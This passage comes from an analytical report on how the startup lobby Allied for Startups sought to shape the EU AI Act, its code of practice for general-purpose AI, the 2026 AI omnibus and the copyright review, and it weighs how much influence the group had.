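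| Similar sandbox rules across the EU | The Commission sets common arrangements (Article 58) | Granted |
| Sandbox entry or certification in under four weeks | Authorities have three months to decide on a sandbox application (Article 58) | Refused |
| Presumption of conformity on leaving a sandbox | Authorities take the exit report "positively into account" (Article 57) | Mostly refused |
| Startups on the advisory committee | Startups are among the groups represented in the advisory forum (Article 67) | Granted |
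| A part in setting standards | Member states help small companies take part (Article 62) | Granted in general terms |
| Realistic rules on data quality | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" (Article 10) | Granted in part |
| No rules for GPAI | Duties for all GPAI model providers (Article 53), with more for models that pose "systemic risk" (Articles 51 and 55) | Refused |
| Protection for open-source AI | Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk (Article 53) | Granted in part |
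| No training-data summary | Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Refused |

Outside general-purpose AI, Allied for Startups' most important loss was that sandbox participants did not get a presumption of conformity. A startup can spend months in a sandbox and still have to complete the ordinary conformity assessment, although its exit report should speed this up. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards get the presumption, which may make standards the more attractive route once they exist. The Act does protect sandbox participants from its fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

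The Act's final rules on models fall between what AFS and the DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for. The maker of the model behind the hiring tool must tell the ten-person company what the model can and cannot do, so that the company can meet its own duties. But the company remains responsible for the tool, and the Act does not require the outside assessment of large models that the alliance wanted. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that few startups could afford to reach.

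The final law requires a summary of all training content, whether or not copyright protects it, which goes further than the Parliament's draft. AFS's description of the draft was inaccurate, but it fits the final law quite well.

When negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, Allied for Startups (AFS) welcomed the sandboxes and the advisory forum but complained of "last-minute obligations" on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Some details did come late, but AFS had by then been arguing against GPAI rules for almost 18 months.

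### How much did AFS matter?

France, Germany and Italy had far more power over the result than AFS did. In November 2023 they proposed that makers of foundation models regulate themselves through company pledges and codes of conduct, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*. Each government had a vote in the Council, and their resistance led the Parliament's negotiators to walk out of a meeting. AFS had asked for much the same approach a few weeks before the proposal, but there is no evidence that it persuaded the three governments.

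The governments had another reason to act, because France and Germany wanted their own AI model makers. France's Mistral AI had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had raised about $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, publicly attacked the proposed rules and helped start an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed.

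*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, gives such companies much of the credit for softening the Act. It finds that EU lawmakers resisted large foreign companies until June 2023, then gave way after companies like Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied through their national governments. These companies had better access to officials, who found their information more credible.

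The timing fits, but Google and Microsoft were lobbying for lighter rules in the same months, so the effects are hard to separate. Wang also overstates the retreat in calling the result little more than self-regulation for most GPAI models, since Article 53 sets binding duties for their makers. The thesis is evidence for the influence of individual companies with government backing, and it would be a mistake to extend its findings to a network of associations like AFS.

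AFS was also one of many groups lobbying on the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found that members of the Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had 28 of these meetings. AFS was not among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings, each of which had at least nine. In November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and other industry groups also warned that rules on foundation models could drive new European companies out of business.

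AFS may have had more effect on the practical help for startups, where it faced less opposition. But the Commission had proposed sandboxes before AFS commented on the Act, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for sandboxes suited to small companies in its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*. AFS probably added to the support for these measures, but no clause in the final Act can be traced to AFS alone.

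## What has it asked for since the Act was passed?

Since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, AFS has asked for simpler rules on the details, more time to comply and wider access to data. It no longer asks lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI (GPAI) out of the Act. The 2026 AI omnibus met its requests for fixed deadlines and a broader right to use sensitive data to counter bias, but did not create a separate legal category for startups.

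### The statements on the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of GPAI providers only in general terms. Article 53, for example, requires a policy for complying with copyright law but does not specify what the policy should contain. The code of practice supplies such details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show this another way.

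Thirteen independent experts drafted the code from September 2024, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Their third draft came out on 11 March 2025. It contained two commitments for all GPAI providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety commitments applied to only "a small number of providers", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

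AFS responded to this draft in a joint statement with other industry associations. In its summary, Allied For Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, it made three requests:

- The code should avoid excessive burdens on innovation.
- Companies that modify or deploy AI models should have legal clarity.
- The obligations should be streamlined, in line with the EU's plans to simplify its rules.

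The Czech signatory, the Confederation of Industry CZ, published the full text as *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). The text called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" but did not name any commitment that the drafters should delete.

AFS dates the statement to 3 April 2025, four days after the deadline for comments on the draft. Its page refers to "12 leading industry organisations" besides AFS but lists 14. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve associations in all. The Czech copy also lists 14 besides AFS, but has the French association Numeum instead of Danish Entrepreneurs. Some associations probably signed late, and AFS may not have updated the number.

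In May, AFS signed a second, more specific statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). The ten signatories included BSA and two other lobby groups for large technology companies, CCIA Europe and DOT Europe. They objected to complex reporting requirements, mandatory outside involvement in risk assessments, and copyright measures that they thought went beyond the Act. They also complained that the effect on companies building on GPAI models was unclear, and asked for enough time to comply.

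AFS does not appear to have published its own submission on the code, so its priorities are hard to identify. A joint statement contains only what all the signatories could accept.

### What the final code changed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and, by its own terms, adds no duties or burdens to those in the Act, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. AFS got a shorter code, with 12 commitments instead of the 18 in the third draft. Ten of the 12 apply only to models with systemic risk.

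It did not get everything it asked for in its May statement. Providers of the most capable models must still bring in independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must also report serious incidents. IAPP reported that industry groups mostly still found the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters had conceded too much to technology companies.

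The Commission dealt with modified models separately, in guidelines it published on 18 July. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a GPAI provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. A startup that fine-tunes such a model by training it further on a few thousand customer emails would use a tiny fraction of that. Even a startup above the limit has GPAI duties only for its own changes.

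This was the clearest success for the April statement. The associations had asked for certainty for "fine-tuners and modifiers", and the guidelines made clear that most of them are not GPAI providers.

### Did the code concern startups at all?

Risto Uuk and Sten Tamkivi argued that it hardly did. Uuk works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, and Tamkivi is a partner at Plural, a fund that invests in young European companies. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) wrote that the code's users would be "global behemoths like Meta and Google". This is the Fortune article that put the number of companies covered by the safety requirements at about ten.

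In their view, national bureaucracy holds startups back far more. Founding a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200, while a founder in Belgium pays over €1,000 in notary fees and may wait weeks. AFS largely agrees on this point, since it campaigns for a single European company form that founders could choose instead of a national one.

The best reply on AFS's side is that rules for models can affect a startup even if it doesn't build one of the ten most capable. When AFS signed the April statement, the Commission had not yet said how much fine-tuning would make a startup a GPAI provider, and a founder deciding whether to adapt an open model had good reason to want to know.

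AFS had a good case on modified models, but its case against safety testing was weak. That reply does not support the May statement's objection to outside risk assessments, because they would have applied to the makers of the most capable models, not to startups fine-tuning them. A startup building on such a model might even benefit if an independent evaluator had tested it first.

### Who had access to the drafters?

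Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting in spring 2025. Nearly 400 organisations took part, but companies that make models were also invited to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up almost half of the reported invitation list. The other participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted written questions in advance and voted on which ones the officials should answer.

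The two groups also obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that providers should not have to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The third draft moved this risk to an optional list. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but it does not prove that their papers caused the change.

The investigation does not name AFS. AFS makes no models, so it would not have qualified for the separate workshops, and the investigation lists representatives of small companies among those with restricted access. If AFS took part in the drafting, it probably had less access than the large companies that have sponsored it.

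### The Apply AI consultation

While the experts were finishing the code, the Commission was preparing its Apply AI strategy, a plan to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. On 4 June 2025, AFS responded to the consultation with *Powering Europe’s AI Ambition Through Startups*. AFS asked the Commission to avoid uncertainty over foundation models and not to undermine the Act's "system-level, risk-based approach" with additional burdens. It also said that continuing uncertainty about the code was making Europe less competitive.

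This position was milder than the one AFS took in October 2023, although the phrase "system-level" still reflects its old argument about the Act's design. The Act's duties for models were due to apply two months later. AFS asked that nothing be added to them but did not ask for their repeal.

Most of the submission was about other obstacles. AFS wanted startups to have access to the EU's planned AI Factories, which offer computing power and data, and wanted large European companies to work with startups more often. It pointed out that European and British companies with fewer than 250 employees made about 1,000 acquisitions in 2019 and 2020, while similar American companies made more than 1,800.

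### Hacktivate AI

AFS and OpenAI took up the same subject at Hacktivate AI, their workshop on 23 September 2025. The participants split into seven groups and had just under four hours to draft proposals. They came from companies such as Nvidia, SAP and Volvo, from startup associations and think tanks, and from public bodies including the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the GPAI rules. The list of participants includes no OpenAI employees.

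Most of the resulting 20 proposals concern training, funding and computing power. Four deal mainly with regulation:

- **A grace period.** Small companies adopting or developing AI for the first time would have until 2030 to comply with the AI Act. High-risk sectors such as healthcare would be excluded.
- **Faster standards.** The EU would quickly adopt two international standards, ISO 42001 on managing AI and ISO 27001 on information security, and favour certified products in public purchasing.
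- **Harmonisation.** EU laws would leave national governments less room to interpret the rules differently.
- **Special AI zones.** Companies in these zones would face lighter rules on competition, state aid and labour, provided that they kept their headquarters in the EU. Governments would receive shares in the companies.

The grace period is hard to assess because the participants excluded high-risk *sectors* from it, while the Act regulates high-risk *uses*. If they meant to exclude high-risk uses as well, the grace period would postpone little, since the Act places few duties on other systems. If they meant only sectors, a startup selling software to rank job applicants might not have to meet the Act's main safeguards until 2030.

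The standards proposal has a similar weakness. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but the Act's high-risk duties apply to each product. A company can therefore meet the standard and still sell a hiring tool that ranks women unfairly.

These proposals should not be treated as AFS policy, because the organisers, Allied for Startups and OpenAI, stated in a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent their views and is not an official position of either. The same applies to a proposal to give every EU citizen €100 a year to spend on AI tools and have the EU negotiate bulk prices with providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That proposal would have directly served OpenAI's commercial interests.

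AFS did endorse some of the results. The Commission published its Apply AI strategy about two weeks after the workshop, and Allied For Startups' *From Strategy to Scale* (2025) said that many of its ideas on skills, monitoring and the public sector "echo the outcomes of Hacktivate AI". The paper singled out the workshop's proposals for individual learning accounts, faster funding and a shared hub for AI in government. It did not mention the grace period or the special zones.

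The resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The Commission had been working on the strategy for months, and two weeks is very little time to change such a document. Commission officials also took part in the workshop, so the ideas could have come from either side. AFS was disappointed with much of the strategy, which it said offered startups no clear way to get the promised computing power and funding.

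### Did AFS ask for a pause?

In the summer of 2025, several groups of companies and investors asked the EU to postpone the Act. In the best-known appeal, in early July, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused.

AFS does not appear to have joined these calls. Its dated list of publications, *Future Innovation*, includes no such call from that summer.

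Its request that autumn sounds similar, but it was for a pause on *new* digital legislation. On 14 October, in *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025), Allied For Startups (AFS) asked the Commission for this pause until companies had adapted to existing laws, among which it listed the AI Act. It also warned that the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 although the technical standards were unfinished. In a shorter version of the paper, it called for "a realistic timeline". AFS was in effect asking for a delay, but it did not propose a date.

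### The AI omnibus

A month later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay of its own in the AI omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems would start once the Commission decided that enough standards and other support were available, or by fixed deadlines at the latest. The same day, Allied for Startups welcomed the link to standards and the extension of some relief to companies slightly above the small-business limit, but regretted that startups were still not "a distinct regulatory category".

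AFS made fuller requests on 17 March 2026 in *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals*. It asked for fixed dates for the high-risk duties, recognition of fast-growing companies, and a clear legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

The European Union published the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in its official journal on 24 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) described it as already in force on 29 July, while ACT's guide gives a date in August.

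#### Fixed dates

AFS got the fixed dates. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Parliament and the Council both thought the Commission's movable start would leave companies unsure when the rules applied. They made the final deadlines the starting dates instead. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms both dates.

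A fixed date makes planning easier, but it applies even if the standards are not ready. AFS had also argued that startups cannot comply with requirements that do not yet exist, which is an argument for waiting until the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, a startup selling a hiring tool in December 2027 will have to interpret the Act without them, as AFS feared would happen in 2026.

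#### Fast-growing companies

AFS got about half of what it wanted on this request. The law extends some of the Act's help for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition but have fewer than 750 employees and stay within certain financial limits. A startup that grows from 240 to 300 employees can therefore keep some of that help.

The new category still depends on size, but AFS wanted the law to take account of rapid growth, thin margins and small compliance teams. A startup that has quickly grown to 900 employees cannot qualify, although a long-established manufacturer with 300 can. A test based on growth would also have problems, because a company's growth rate can change sharply from one year to the next, and the rules it had to follow could change too.

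#### Sensitive data and bias

Here the law closely matches AFS's request. For example, a startup that sells a voice assistant to shops might want to test whether it misunderstands customers from some ethnic groups more often than others. The test requires data on ethnic origin, which EU privacy law specially protects. The original Act gave an express legal basis for such tests only to providers of high-risk systems, which do not include a shop's voice assistant.

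The omnibus extends that legal basis to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and under the same safeguards. The startup could not, for example, use real data on ethnic origin if artificial data would be enough.

#### The case against the omnibus

Civil-society groups opposed the law as a whole. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argued that the Commission should have supported companies with guidance, resources and enforcement capacity instead of reopening the Act before its main duties had started. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the wider digital omnibus with the positions of large technology companies and concluded that the Commission had adopted many of the companies' messages, including exceptions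 for small companies and greater freedom to use data. AFS had asked for both, although the published summary of the analysis does not mention AFS.

AFS's argument about timing holds up well against this criticism. The EU acknowledged in the law that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. More guidance would have helped startups, but it could not have fully replaced the missing standards by August 2026. But the delay also means that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

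### The copyright review

AFS's latest known statement on AI concerns copyright. The Commission was considering changes to the Copyright Directive, and AFS responded on 24 June 2026 with *Making Europe’s copyright framework work for innovation*, which it posted on its website on 7 July. AFS asked the Commission to confirm that the directive's exceptions for analysing works by computer cover training AI models. It also wanted clear, machine-readable ways for rightsholders to opt out.

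AFS rejected mandatory licensing, under which AI companies would have to pay for the works they train on. It also rejected a presumption that a company had used a protected work if it failed to meet its transparency duties. AFS argued that a startup cannot negotiate with thousands of rightsholders and that large companies could absorb the costs of both measures more easily.

That is a reasonable concern for a startup training its own model, but lawmakers could address it by exempting small companies or charging them less. AFS did not discuss either option. Like its 2023 position on GPAI rules, the broader exemption it wanted would also benefit the largest model makers, which train on far more material.

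One of its requests is also in tension with the code of practice. AFS wanted publicly accessible data to stay free of restrictions on crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, where these would defeat the right to analyse works. Many publishers use such restrictions to opt out of this analysis, and companies that sign the code promise to respect them. A startup might see a newspaper's block on AI crawlers as a barrier AFS wants removed, even though the newspaper would see it as exercising its rights.

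AFS does not appear to have commented publicly on the final text of the omnibus.
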